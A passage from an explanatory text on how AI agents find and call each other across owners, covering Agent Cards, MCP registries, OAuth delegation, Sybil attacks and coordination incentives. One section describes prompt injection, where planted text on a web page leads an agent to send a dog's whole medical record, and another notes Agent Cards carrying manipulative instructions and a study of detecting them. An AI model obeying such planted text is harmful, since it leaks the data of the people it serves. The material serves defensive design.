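N × (n₁/N) × (n₂/N) = n₁n₂/N.

The dog owner's program searches for pages with both "dog" and "mirror", and can query only two of four sites. The numbers in the table are invented.

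| Site | Documents | With "dog" | With "mirror" | Expected with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 2,000 | 1,600 | 10 | 8 |
| Zoology department | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Pet shop | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 30 |
| Glazier | 800 | 8 | 700 | 7 |

The program queries the pet shop and the zoology department. The shop's mirrors are all toys for budgerigars, and none of those pages mentions dogs, so the shop returns nothing useful. The program never queries the clinic, even though all ten of the clinic's documents containing "mirror" might be about dogs that lick mirrors.

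The formula went wrong because the words did not occur independently. A summary could count pairs of words instead, but 10,000 words form almost 50 million pairs, so the summary might be larger than the store. Adjusting the estimates based on search results takes less storage. If the shop keeps returning nothing for questions about dog behaviour, the program can lower its estimate for the shop on that subject. It should also occasionally query sites with low estimates, since otherwise it could not correct an estimate that was too low, as the clinic's was.

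### Sending the query and merging the answers

With only four sites, the program could ask all of them, but this becomes impractical as the network grows. If 1,000 sites each receive 10,000 searches a day from their own users and pass every one to all the others, each site must answer about 10 million queries a day. If each search goes to only two sites, the average falls to 20,000, although popular sites will get far more. Asking every site would also waste many messages, since about two-thirds of the public SPARQL endpoints in the index described earlier were unavailable at any given time.

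Sites that don't have a list of all the others can pass a query from neighbour to neighbour. If the first site asks four neighbours and each site that receives the query passes it to three more, the sites send 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 + 972 = 1,456 messages in six steps, not counting replies. In a network with many loops, many of these messages go to sites that have already received the query.

Merging is hard because each site scores its documents in its own way. The zoology department might give its two best pages 0.9 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the shop gives its best two 42 and 38 on a scale with no upper limit. A program that sorted by raw score would put the shop's pages first. It could divide each score by the highest from the same site, but then the shop's best page, however useless, would tie with the department's best. Multiplying by the expected number of matches would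 break the tie in favour of the shop, because the mistake in the summary would affect the ranking again.

Sites that run the same scoring program can still give the same page different scores. Such programs usually give more weight to rare words, and each site measures rarity in its own store. "Mirror" is in 0.5 per cent of the clinic's documents and almost 90 per cent of the glazier's, so the word would get a lot of weight on the clinic's site and very little on the glazier's.

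The searcher can use the summaries to give every site the same word weights. It adds up the columns in the table, finds that "mirror" is in 860 of the 8,800 documents and "dog" in 2,708, and sends weights based on these totals along with the query. The scores are then comparable if all the sites use the same formula and apply it honestly. If the searcher can't rely on that, it can download the top few pages from each site and score them itself. This is slower, and one program does the ranking again, but an owner can no longer move a page up by giving it a high score.

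### How AI agents find each other

AI agents that look for other agents face the same problem of describing and choosing. *Agent2Agent* (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets an agent pass a task to an agent with a different owner. So that other agents can find an agent, its owner publishes an "Agent Card", a small file at a standard address on the owner's site. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the card's 14 fields, eight of them compulsory. The fields include the agent's name, a description, the address to call, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its skills. Each skill has a description and may have sample requests. The clinic's card might offer a skill called "assess symptoms in dogs", with "Why does my dog lick mirrors?" as a sample request.

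The agent that needs help usually gives the text of the card to a language model, which decides whether to use the service, often without any person checking. The model can match a question about licking to a skill about symptoms, even if they share no words. But the clinic writes the description itself, and the description doesn't show how much the clinic knows. Unlike a table of word counts, the text can also contain instructions meant to influence the model that reads it.

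A2A standardises the card but doesn't specify how an agent learns that a card exists. The agent may get the address from a curated list or from the user, or it may guess that a certain site has a card. Several directories are meant to fill this gap. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches, including the registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI programs to tools and data on "MCP servers".

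| System | Who keeps the descriptions | How a program finds one |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Each agent's owner | Fetches the card from the owner's site |
| MCP registry | A central registry | Requests the list, or one entry by its identifier |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A managed company directory | Uses the directory's portal or interface |
| AGNTCY | Many linked directories | Searches by skill, using a shared classification |
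| NANDA | A small index that points to fuller records | Looks up the index, then fetches the record |

AGNTCY is the closest of these to the four-step search, because a program can search for a capability without already knowing an agent's name. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes separate directories that share their indexes. Because the directories use a shared classification of skills, a program doesn't have to interpret each owner's written description, but each owner still decides which skills to claim.

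### Who vouches for an entry

Signing an Agent Card is optional for its owner. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that it doesn't verify the card's claims, so a correctly signed card can still list a skill that the agent lacks.

*Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes stronger guarantees for the NANDA index. The index would hold very little and point to a record called AgentFacts, which contains signed statements about the agent's code and capabilities. The issuer of a statement can revoke it, and the record's list of addresses expires after a set time so that an old address can't stay in use indefinitely. Fetching an Agent Card reveals the request to the agent's host, but the proposal includes an option that hides who is asking.

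These features would deal well with out-of-date addresses. For capabilities, users would have to trust whoever signed the statement instead of the agent's owner, and a signature from an organisation that never tested the agent is weak evidence of what it can do. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a working index where people sign in with a Google account and ownership controls govern changes to entries. That makes it harder for a stranger to alter the clinic's entry, but nobody has to test whether the clinic's agent can diagnose a dog.

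### What the directories contain

Public Agent Cards are still very rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million Internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Companies may use many more agents on private networks, which such a search can't reach. But an agent that visited sites at random would almost never find another, so in practice it depends on directories.

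The MCP registry is much larger. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026, with 72,606 records of their versions. The registry's format has no place to define the tools a server offers, so a program has to start or contact the server to find out. Only 35.9 per cent of the records gave the address of a server that was supposed to be running, while 73.1 per cent listed software to download. Much of the registry is therefore a catalogue of programs that users run themselves, and its size is a poor measure of how many independent sites are ready to answer a query.

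Other directories have many invalid entries. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 7,223 of the 16,646 servers listed on MCP.so (43 per cent) and 3,765 of the 14,280 on MCP Market (26 per cent) were valid. A directory may also hold more entries than its searches return. In April 2026, searches of Agentverse, a directory of agents, returned nothing beyond result 9,999, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), so they could not list every agent in a larger category.

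It is less clear how quickly entries go out of date. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the MCP registry for 89 days, as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of entries had changed in some way, but only 3.3 per cent had a new description. Three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for 61 per cent of the changes.

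An unchanged description may still be wrong, because the server behind it can change or disappear. Bharti notes that he measured only whether the text stayed the same. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that the main reason for leaving entries out of its tests was that their servers never started, which was almost three times as common as servers requiring login details. It also cites a study by Padilla of 414 MCP servers on the open Internet, in which 41.6 per cent of the confirmed servers vanished within three days. The samples differ, but together they suggest that entries last far longer than the servers they describe.

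Bharti's results are also useful to a site that keeps summaries of other sites. He recommends rechecking a description whenever a digital fingerprint of its text changes, along with a regular sweep of the whole catalogue. A site that had time to recheck only 5 per cent of the registry, and chose the servers that had changed most often in the past, would have caught only about 20 per cent of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, because very few of them had changed before. It would also have missed all the new servers.

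False descriptions are the least well measured. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people independently label the 310 Agent Cards for manipulation, and the two agreed on 96.8 per cent of them. These labels don't show how many of the agents can do what their owners promise.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen cards automatically. When they planted manipulations in real cards, the best model caught 97.0 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of harmless cards. On a separate set of artificial cards, the share caught ranged from 25.8 to 92.3 per cent across nine models. Even the best model would produce mostly false alarms where malicious cards are rare. If one card in 310 were malicious, wrongly flagging 1.7 per cent of the harmless ones would produce about five false alarms for each malicious card.

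## Messages, identity and permission between sites

Once an agent has found another agent, it has to ask it for something. Suppose the dog owner asks the clinic's agent why her dog licks mirrors. The clinic's store has no good answer, so its agent contacts the university's agent, which can consult a specialist in animal behaviour. The request makes two hops, from the owner to the clinic and from the clinic to the university. At each hop, the two sides have to settle five matters:

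- *Format*: whether the receiver can read the message
- *Meaning*: whether both sides understand its terms in the same way
- *Sender*: who is speaking
- *Principal*: for whom the sender is speaking
- *Permission*: what the receiver may do or disclose in reply

The first hop, from the owner to the clinic, is fairly easy. She writes in ordinary language and logs in to her account, and the clinic already knows which dog is hers. The second hop, from the clinic to the university, is harder because the university has never dealt with her, and perhaps not with the clinic either. The university knows only what the clinic's agent reports about her.

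### Shared format and shared meaning

Differences in format are usually easy to notice. For example, version 1.0 of A2A renamed the task state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), the version's changes broke every program that read messages in the previous format. But a difference in meaning may cause no error. If the clinic uses "urgent" for cases that need attention within a day, and the university uses it for anything due this month, both programs will process the message normally and the dog will wait for weeks.

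In the 1990s, researchers tried to solve this problem with languages for agents. A message in KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) had an outer layer that gave its type, such as "ask-one" or "tell". The outer layer could also name the language of the content and the *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defined the terms. FIPA-ACL, from a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, had a similar layout but stricter definitions of message types. For instance, an agent that sent an "inform" message had to believe the statement in it.

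Naming an ontology only helps if someone has written it and both sites have adopted it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out in 1998 that FIPA's definitions had another weakness, because they depended on what an agent believed, and nobody outside the agent could check that.

Humphrys thought it was probably too early to define such languages. He cited an MIT student project that had made limited progress in running a society of minds over the Internet with symbolic messages. Programs by different authors, which use different methods and can't interpret each other's goals, can't exchange much useful information. He therefore wanted to start with numerical weights. Even if some of the minds reasoned in symbols, a numerical program could learn from results which mind to follow in each state.

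This solves his own problem well, where each world's author has already defined the possible actions. It would not help the clinic explain that the dog is allergic to a certain sedative. Numbers such as W-values also need a shared meaning.

Language models have made formal vocabularies less necessary, because they can usually work out that "licks mirrors" and "repetitive oral behaviour" may refer to the same thing. But the receiving model's interpretation is a guess, and the sender doesn't see it. Fixed fields with exact definitions are much safer for prices, dates and permissions.

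### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version of MCP on 28 July 2026. If the clinic's agent used it as a client, to search the university's store, the exchange would go like this:

1. The client may ask what the server can do, although this step is now optional.
2. It requests a list of tools, which it can keep for as long as the server indicates.
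3. It calls a tool by name and supplies the search terms. The request also contains the protocol version, the client's name and the features it supports.
4. The server returns a result or replies that it needs more information, such as a confirmation from the user. In that case, the client repeats the original request with the answer attached.

Earlier versions began with a handshake and could keep a session open. Now each request is complete in itself, so any of the university's machines can answer it. If the server needs to link several requests, it can give the client a reference to send back later, much as Humphrys's servers gave each run an identification number.

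Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from that user's client. The project set this rule so that every question would trace back to something the user or their agent started.

The new version also phases out "sampling", which lets a server request text from the client's language model. Sampling brought MCP closer to joint reasoning between sites, because each side could use the other's abilities during a single request. Without it, a server can only supply its own abilities to the client. Developers can still use sampling for at least a year, but the project advises against it in new programs.

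### Agent2Agent

With A2A, the clinic's agent can hand over a whole task without knowing how the university's agent will do it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution", meaning agents don't have to share their thoughts, plans or tools.

After reading the Agent Card, the clinic's agent sends a message. The university's agent either answers at once or creates a task with its own number. The clinic's agent can check the task's status, receive updates, cancel the task or list all the tasks it is allowed to see. For a task that takes hours, the university's agent can send notifications to an address that the clinic provides. The same notification may arrive twice, so the clinic's program has to recognise repeats, like the server that received "add 0.15" twice.

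Knowing a task's number should not be enough to read the task. Ghumare adds that the university should give the same reply whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise, an outsider could learn which tasks exist by trying many numbers.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What it connects | An AI program with tools and data | One agent with another |
| What it standardises | Listing and calling tools, asking for more input, and an optional method of authorization | Agent Cards and their signatures, messages, tasks and updates |
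| What it leaves to owners | Which tools to offer, what they do and who may use them | Which agents to trust, what skills mean and how an agent does its work |
| Current version | 28 July 2026 | 1.0 (March 2026) |

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and the protocol joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A, including direct competitors, and no single company controls it. Each site's owner chooses whose requests to accept, even though the Agentic AI Foundation decides how the protocols change.

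Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, is one of the uses the foundation lists. It passes tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. These agents have different owners, but Huawei sets the terms for the whole platform, whereas no company does that for the clinic and the university.

Like MCP, A2A mainly supports trade in services. Two agents could use it to exchange partial results and revise their work in response, but their owners would have to design that exchange themselves.

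### Passing on a narrower permission

Suppose the dog's medical record is on the clinic's server and the university's agent needs part of it. The safest form of delegation gives each agent only what it needs for its share of the task:

| Who grants permission | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dog owner | Clinic's agent | The dog's whole record, and one appointment for up to £100 |
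| Clinic's agent | University's agent | Behaviour notes and videos, until midnight |
| University's agent | Video-analysis company | One video, for ten minutes |

No agent can pass on more than it received. The video company never gets permission to book an appointment, and the university's agent can't give the company the dog's blood tests.

To enforce such limits, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their data without revealing their password. The program receives a *token*, a piece of data that works like a temporary pass. The Agentic AI Foundation describes two separate roles: an authorization server identifies the user and issues the token, and the server that holds the data checks the token and applies its own rules.

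If the university's agent has no token, the clinic's server refuses its request and indicates which permissions the agent needs. The agent then directs the dog owner to the clinic's authorization server, where she logs in and approves access to the behaviour notes. The agent receives a token for the clinic's record server and attaches it to every request.

The Model Context Protocol requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and not to pass on any others. Without this rule, each site could forward the token it had received, and every company along the chain might get the owner's permission to read the whole record.

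Asking the owner to approve each new token would soon become tiresome. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), instead lets a program exchange its token for a narrower one that identifies both the owner and the program now acting for her. The new token can also list earlier programs in the chain for information, but the server must not use them to decide whether to grant access.

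A2A lets agents pass a request for permission back up the chain. The video company's agent pauses its task if it needs something that the university's agent can't authorise. The university's agent can then pause its own task and ask the clinic's agent, which can ask the owner. Ghumare recommends sending passwords and tokens outside this chain, because every agent in it could read them. Pausing a task grants no permission, and a permission obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages.

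An agent's permissions can grow over time even if they narrow from site to site. Under MCP's guidance, an agent that needs another permission should request a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as useful for long tasks that involve several systems. But an agent that needed permission to book one appointment may still have it in later tokens, long after making the booking.

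### When the receiver has wider rights

Suppose the university's agent can read 40,000 case files at its animal hospital, because the staff there also use the agent. The clinic's agent asks for similar cases. If the university's agent answers using all its own access rights, it may send the clinic other people's names and their animals' medical histories. This can happen even if nobody has stolen a password and the clinic has asked for nothing improper.

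Security specialists call it the *confused deputy problem* when a program with wide rights uses them for someone who doesn't have those rights. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists this problem first among attacks.

The university's agent should do only what both its own rights and the requester's permission allow. If its rights cover 40,000 files and the request comes with permission for one, it should be able to open only that one. This works only if the university knows on whose behalf the clinic is asking. If the clinic's agent calls in its own name, the university may know which program is calling but not whether it is acting for the dog owner, a vet or someone who has broken into the owner's account.

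Companies often grant permissions for many people at once. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise an MCP server for a whole organisation. Employees get access through their existing groups the first time they log in. This saves a lot of work and spares employees requests they would probably approve without reading, but they may not realise what the agent can now do in their name.

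### When a model takes text for an instruction

Precise permissions matter more when the agent uses a language model. The model receives its owner's instructions, the user's question and any text from other sites as one sequence of tokens (pieces of text). Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to treat the parts differently. But the model learns this distinction from examples, so it can get it wrong.

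A university page might contain the sentence "Obtain the animal's full medical history before giving advice." A vet would take this as guidance, but the clinic's agent might take it as an instruction and send the university the whole record. Deliberately writing such text to mislead a model is an attack called *prompt injection*.

Humphrys's numerical messages are much less exposed to this problem. A false Q-value can make a mind choose the wrong action, but an ordinary selection program will not treat the number as a new instruction. Humphrys preferred numbers because they were easier to agree on, and this added safety is another good reason to use them wherever they are enough.

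Verifying the sender doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the misleading text may come from a visitor's comment on a genuine university page, or the university itself may be dishonest. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage when it succeeds. Limiting the damage is more dependable, because it doesn't require the model to recognise every attack. If the agent's token covers only one video, the server will refuse to give it the rest of the record, even if an attack has misled the model.

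### One party posing as many

A digital signature can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys have different owners. This limitation affects every method that counts independent sites, including the earlier suggestion to ask three sites for a value and take the middle one.

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, suppose a network requires each member to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing but is still within reach of an ordinary laptop. Someone with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can then pass as 1,000 members. If members can solve their puzzles at different times, even one laptop can pass as many members by solving one puzzle after another. The network could instead ask existing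 members to vouch for new ones, but false members can vouch for each other.

The current version of MCP moves towards identifying a client by a Web address where its owner publishes a description of it. The IETF has a draft of this method. It lets the university check that the description came from the clinic's domain, but an owner with 50 domains can publish 50 valid descriptions.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggest giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Others dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions.

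*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the link between an agent and the person it acts for. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with credentials for agents. It also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into exact rules that people can check. This would be convenient, but ordinary language is still ambiguous. "Share whatever the specialist needs" could cover the behaviour notes or the whole record, so the owner should see the resulting rule before it takes effect.

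Neither proposal prevents one party from posing as many parties unless whoever issues the identifiers checks that the applicants are different people or organisations. Such an issuer would be a central authority in Douceur's sense.

### Standards and actual practice

NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect its identity to a person's, and how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. They plan a practical guide based on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. Their first project covers only agents inside organisations, where owners have more control. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar clinic calling the university's agent.

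The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, is due to present the next steps in November 2026. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops OpenID Connect, warned NIST of a gap between what people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

Measurements by Zhou and Zhang (2026) support this warning. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, they identified 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55 per cent exposed tools without authentication. Some of these may not need a login, such as a server that searches public zoology pages, so the percentage doesn't show how many are unsafe. But Zhou and Zhang also report widespread weaknesses among the servers that do use authentication.

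A smaller study, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), sampled 179 server addresses from two public registries. Whether a server checked its callers depended strongly on where it was hosted, and 94.6 per cent of the servers on commercial hosting platforms required OAuth. Cloudflare's network hosted 85.5 per cent of the servers that responded. A hosting company's good default can protect owners who know little about security, but it also means that many apparently independent sites depend on the same company to check who is calling.

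### Privacy and open access

Anyone can read the university's zoology pages without giving a name. If the university required every agent to identify its user, it could learn which dog owners were worried about a nervous disease in their pets. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, sites could also combine their records of its visits. People who couldn't get an accepted identifier would lose access, and the organisations that issue identifiers would gain considerable power over who can use the Web.

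One reply is to require identification only when an action could do real harm. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified for agents that can greatly affect the world, for instance by making payments or contacting people. The dog owner's agent could then read public pages anonymously and identify itself only when booking an appointment.

A person can also prove a fact about herself without revealing her identity. In May 2025, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published version 2.0 of its standard for *verifiable credentials*, which are digitally signed statements that a person can show to others. With a suitable form of signature, the owner could prove that she is a client of a registered vet without giving her name. OpenID Connect can also give each site a different identifier for the same person. These methods make it harder for sites to combine their records, although a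 distinctive question or a payment could still reveal who she is.

Supporters of identifiers can also point out that anonymous access is already shrinking. Some public databases limit requests and could give known agents a higher limit. That would help the clinic's agent, but it could make identification compulsory in practice if the anonymous limit became too low for useful work. To keep a site open to anonymous agents, its operators would have to reserve enough capacity for them and accept that one owner may use many.

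## Coordination among owners with different aims

Even if the clinic and the university can identify each other's agents and limit what those agents may do, the two owners can want different things. The clinic may want a fast answer for its client, while the university would rather keep its computers free for research. Heylighen concedes in *Towards a Global Brain* that human society has the same problem, and compares society to slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live either together or alone. He expected trade and technology to bind people more closely, but a good connection between two owners doesn't give either of them a reason to use it for the other's benefit.

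### Exaggerated losses

Humphrys's selection server relies on the losses that the minds report. In the earlier example, the food mind stood to lose 2 and the predator mind 5, so the animal ran. Suppose the two minds are on sites with different owners. If the food mind's owner reports a loss of 6 rather than 2, the animal eats instead of running.

This is very hard to detect. A's owner can produce the 6 by multiplying all the food mind's Q-values by three, so that eating is worth 30 and running away 24. The mind still prefers the same action in every state, so testing it on its own would not reveal the change. The owner may not be lying, because hunger and danger have no common unit. B's owner can respond by multiplying by ten, and after a few rounds the server can learn nothing from the numbers.

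Humphrys doesn't discuss misreporting, but he lists an option that gives each mind an adjustable "strength". Whoever assembles the society could lower A's strength. The common scale would then be that person's judgement of how much each goal matters, which works for one person's robot but not for a network whose owners disagree.

Payment is a more promising remedy. Humphrys describes a weight as what a mind is willing to "pay" to win, and mentions an "Economy of Mind", based on work by the AI researcher Eric Baum, in which the selection server redistributes payments. Suppose the losses are in pounds and the winner must pay the loss reported by the other side, an arrangement economists call a second-price auction. If both owners are honest, B wins, pays £2 and avoids a loss of £5, so its owner is £3 better off. If A's owner reports a loss of £6, A wins but pays £5 to avoid a loss of £2, so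 its owner is £3 worse off. A's report affects whether A wins but not the price of winning, so its owner can't gain by lying.

The rule has weaknesses on an open network:

- *The money has to go somewhere.* If B receives it, B's owner can raise a losing report from £5 to £5.90 and collect more from A. If the server's owner keeps it, that owner can invent a rival who reports £5.90.
- *One owner can pose as two.* Suppose that the server adds up the losses on each side and charges a site only if its report changed the result. A's owner sets up a second site, and each reports £6. Their total of £12 beats B's £5, and either site would have won without the other. Neither changed the result, so neither pays.
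- *Rich owners win more often.* A pet-food company can bid more than an animal charity, even if the charity's clients have more at stake.

*Markets and Computation* argues that markets are well suited to software that runs across many computers and serves "different owners pursuing different goals". It attributes cooperation in markets to rules such as suppressing force and protecting trademarks. Somebody has to enforce these rules, and a trademark helps buyers only if others can't copy it.

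The server could instead keep a record of each site's reports and divide every new report by that site's average. If A's reports average 4 and B's average 5, A's loss of 2 becomes 0.5 and B's loss of 5 becomes 1, so B wins. Tripling all of A's reports changes nothing, because 6 divided by 12 is still 0.5. A's owner could exaggerate only in this state, but that would raise A's average and weaken its later reports. The drawback is that every site ends up with about the same influence, however trivial its goal, so an owner with ten sites gets about ten times the influence of an owner with one.

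Reputation in the usual sense works better for claims that someone can check. If the clinic's agent promises a reply within an hour and takes a day, the university can record this and rely on the agent less. But nothing that happens later can disprove A's claim that it would have lost 6. A bad reputation also matters little to an owner who can start again under a new name.

An audit has the same limit. An auditor with access to A's program can confirm that it calculates its W-values from its Q-values correctly, but not that starvation deserves 30 points. When claims can be checked, occasional audits can deter lying if the penalty is large enough. If a false claim earns £2 and the auditor checks one claim in fifty, the penalty has to exceed £100 to make lying unprofitable on average. The owner of an independent site may leave instead of paying, so the network would need to collect a deposit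 in advance.

### Taking without giving

Owners can also weaken a shared system by using it without contributing anything. Heylighen expected reciprocity to prevent this. He argued that people stop answering someone who never answers them, and that the intelligent Web could require users to provide some knowledge in return for using it.

Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central server, had no such condition. Adar and Huberman found in *Free riding on Gnutella* (2000) that most of its users shared no files. They modified a Gnutella program to record the messages that passed through it during 24 hours in August 2000. Computers on the network announced how many files they were sharing, so Adar and Huberman could count contributions directly. After removing some ambiguous addresses, they had data on 33,335 computers and 3.1 million files.

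About 66 per cent of the computers shared no files. The top 1 per cent shared 37 per cent of the files, and the top 20 per cent shared 98 per cent. Many of the shared files were of little interest to anyone. Of the roughly 11,600 computers that shared files, 63 per cent never answered a search in the sample, while the top 1 per cent gave nearly half of the answers. The number of files on a computer was almost useless for predicting how many searches it answered.

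Adar and Huberman couldn't see who downloaded what or how long each computer stayed connected. Some of the silent computers may therefore have been online only briefly, but that can't explain why two-thirds of them announced no files.

A network like this is much less decentralised than it looks, because a few computers in effect become its central servers. Users depend on them even though nobody chose them for that role. Free riders can also put useful computers out of reach. A Gnutella search travelled only a limited number of steps, so a computer that offered nothing could take a place within range that a more useful one might have had.

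Later researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) updated the figures from 2000 and reported that the network's performance was getting worse. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* used mathematical models and concluded that such networks can work well even with a lot of free riding. The second view is plausible for files, because copying a file uses few of its owner's resources and gives the person who downloads it another copy to share. It is less reassuring for AI agents, because the university's agent has to do new computing for each question, and its answer about one dog may be of no use to anyone else.

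Heylighen's condition might help, but it is easy to meet with worthless contributions. Adar and Huberman recall that dial-up bulletin boards once required people to upload files before they could download any. Some users uploaded their own bad artwork or randomly generated text. Napster, another file-sharing service, put downloaded files in a shared folder by default, and users often got around that too. A site that asks for knowledge in return therefore has to judge what it receives, which may take more work than answering the question.

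Strict exchange would also shut out people with little to offer. The zoology department may want a video of the dog, but it probably wants nothing from the glazier. Credits that people could earn on one site and spend on another would solve this, and they would be a form of money. Adar and Huberman suggest a market in computing resources, while noting that people also contribute for prestige, as programmers do to the Linux operating system. Prestige may well persuade a university to keep a public database running, but it is less likely to persuade a company to answer thousands of automated requests that no person will read.

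### When everyone acts on old information

Even honest owners who all contribute can interfere with each other if their information is out of date. Suppose 100 agents share two equally fast servers, and each agent wants the less busy one. Every 15 minutes, a fifth of the agents on each server reconsider and choose whichever server looks less busy. Initially, 60 agents are on the first server.

If the agents see the current numbers, the first server soon has between about 44 and 56 users. If their information is an hour old, they keep leaving the first server long after it has become the less busy one, then keep returning long after it has filled up. Its number of users falls to 20 and then swings between about 17 and 83, although no agent makes a mistake given the information it has.

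Each new user of a server makes it less attractive to the others, so competition for a server acts like the negative links described earlier. Old values can therefore keep the system from ever settling.

Huberman and Hogg, who had predicted abrupt changes in spreading activation, described such systems in 1988 as computational ecologies. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) summarises the work that followed, including a 1989 paper in which Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed that simulations agreed with the theory. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the equation for two resources:

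df/dt = −α(f − ρ), where ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/2σ)].

Here f is the share of agents that use the first resource. Each agent reconsiders its choice α times per unit of time on average, and each time chooses the first resource with probability ρ. G₁ and G₂ are the payoffs from the two resources, which depend on how many agents use each, and σ measures the agents' uncertainty about these payoffs. The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so ρ is one half if the payoffs are equal and close to 1 if the first is much better. If information arrives after a delay τ, ρ depends on the value f had τ earlier.

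When their information has no delay or uncertainty, the agents divide themselves between the two resources so that both give the same payoff and no agent gains by switching. More uncertainty moves them towards an even split, even if an uneven one would be better. A long delay causes oscillation and sometimes chaos, in which the share of agents using each resource fluctuates irregularly and a tiny initial difference leads to a completely different course. For one set of payoffs that Youssefmir and Huberman use, a standard calculation shows that the system is stable only if the delay is less than about 0.6 of the average time between an agent's decisions. Agents that reconsider every ten minutes would therefore need information less than about six minutes old to remain stable.

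Reconsidering less often would help, and so would diversity among agents. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) proposes creating this diversity by letting agents change how they decide as well as what they choose. In an example from Youssefmir and Huberman, agents choose among 100 strategies, which use information delayed by 5 to 45 time units. At first, 99 per cent of the agents use the shortest delay, and the system is chaotic. Each strategy then attracts agents in proportion to its share of the total payoff. The population becomes more varied, and f settles down after some oscillation. Agents with different delays react at different times, so they no longer all move to the same resource at once.

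This procedure can run without a central controller, which makes it attractive for independent sites. However, each owner needs to know how well other strategies have done, and competing owners may not want to report this truthfully.

The system is also less stable than the equations suggest. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, f stayed near its expected value for long periods, interrupted by sudden bursts of activity. Many different mixtures of strategies keep the system stable, so the population drifts among them at random until it reaches one that doesn't. The rewards then restore stability. In a simpler simulation with three strategies, faster switching made the bursts shorter but more frequent. An operator could easily mistake a long quiet period for the end of the problem.

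Independent owners may provide some useful variety without trying. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* compares two kinds. If agents differ in which resource they prefer, the system becomes steadier but settles at a worse division of the work. If they differ in how hard it is for them to switch, then in the ideal case of infinitely many agents the system settles at the same division as it would without those differences. Small differences in contracts, software and habits might therefore do more good than a uniform standard for choosing servers.

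Delayed information can also affect whether owners contribute. *Beliefs and Cooperation* models a group whose members decide whether to help based on how many others seem to be helping. In a simulated group of ten opportunists, delayed information led to large swings between helping and not helping. More uncertainty or more variety among the members steadied the group, whatever the delay.

Late penalties can have a similar effect, which is a problem for anyone who relies on audits. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents adapt to an institution's rewards and punishments. If these arrive too late, behaviour oscillates or runs away, and the cause is how strongly agents react to old signals rather than learning itself. The paper also cites Iijima's 2012 analysis of a class of models in which delay does not affect stability. An auditor would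 therefore have to test the particular system rather than assume that a slow response is merely less effective.

### How groups of AI agents fail

The agents in these models are very simple, whereas an agent with a language model can explain, bargain and make promises. This may help owners coordinate, but it doesn't remove their conflicts of interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways groups of AI agents can fail by the agents' objectives and by what people want from them.

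| Failure | What it means | Example with the dog owner |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate | The clinic's agent and the university's agent each expect the other to book the specialist |
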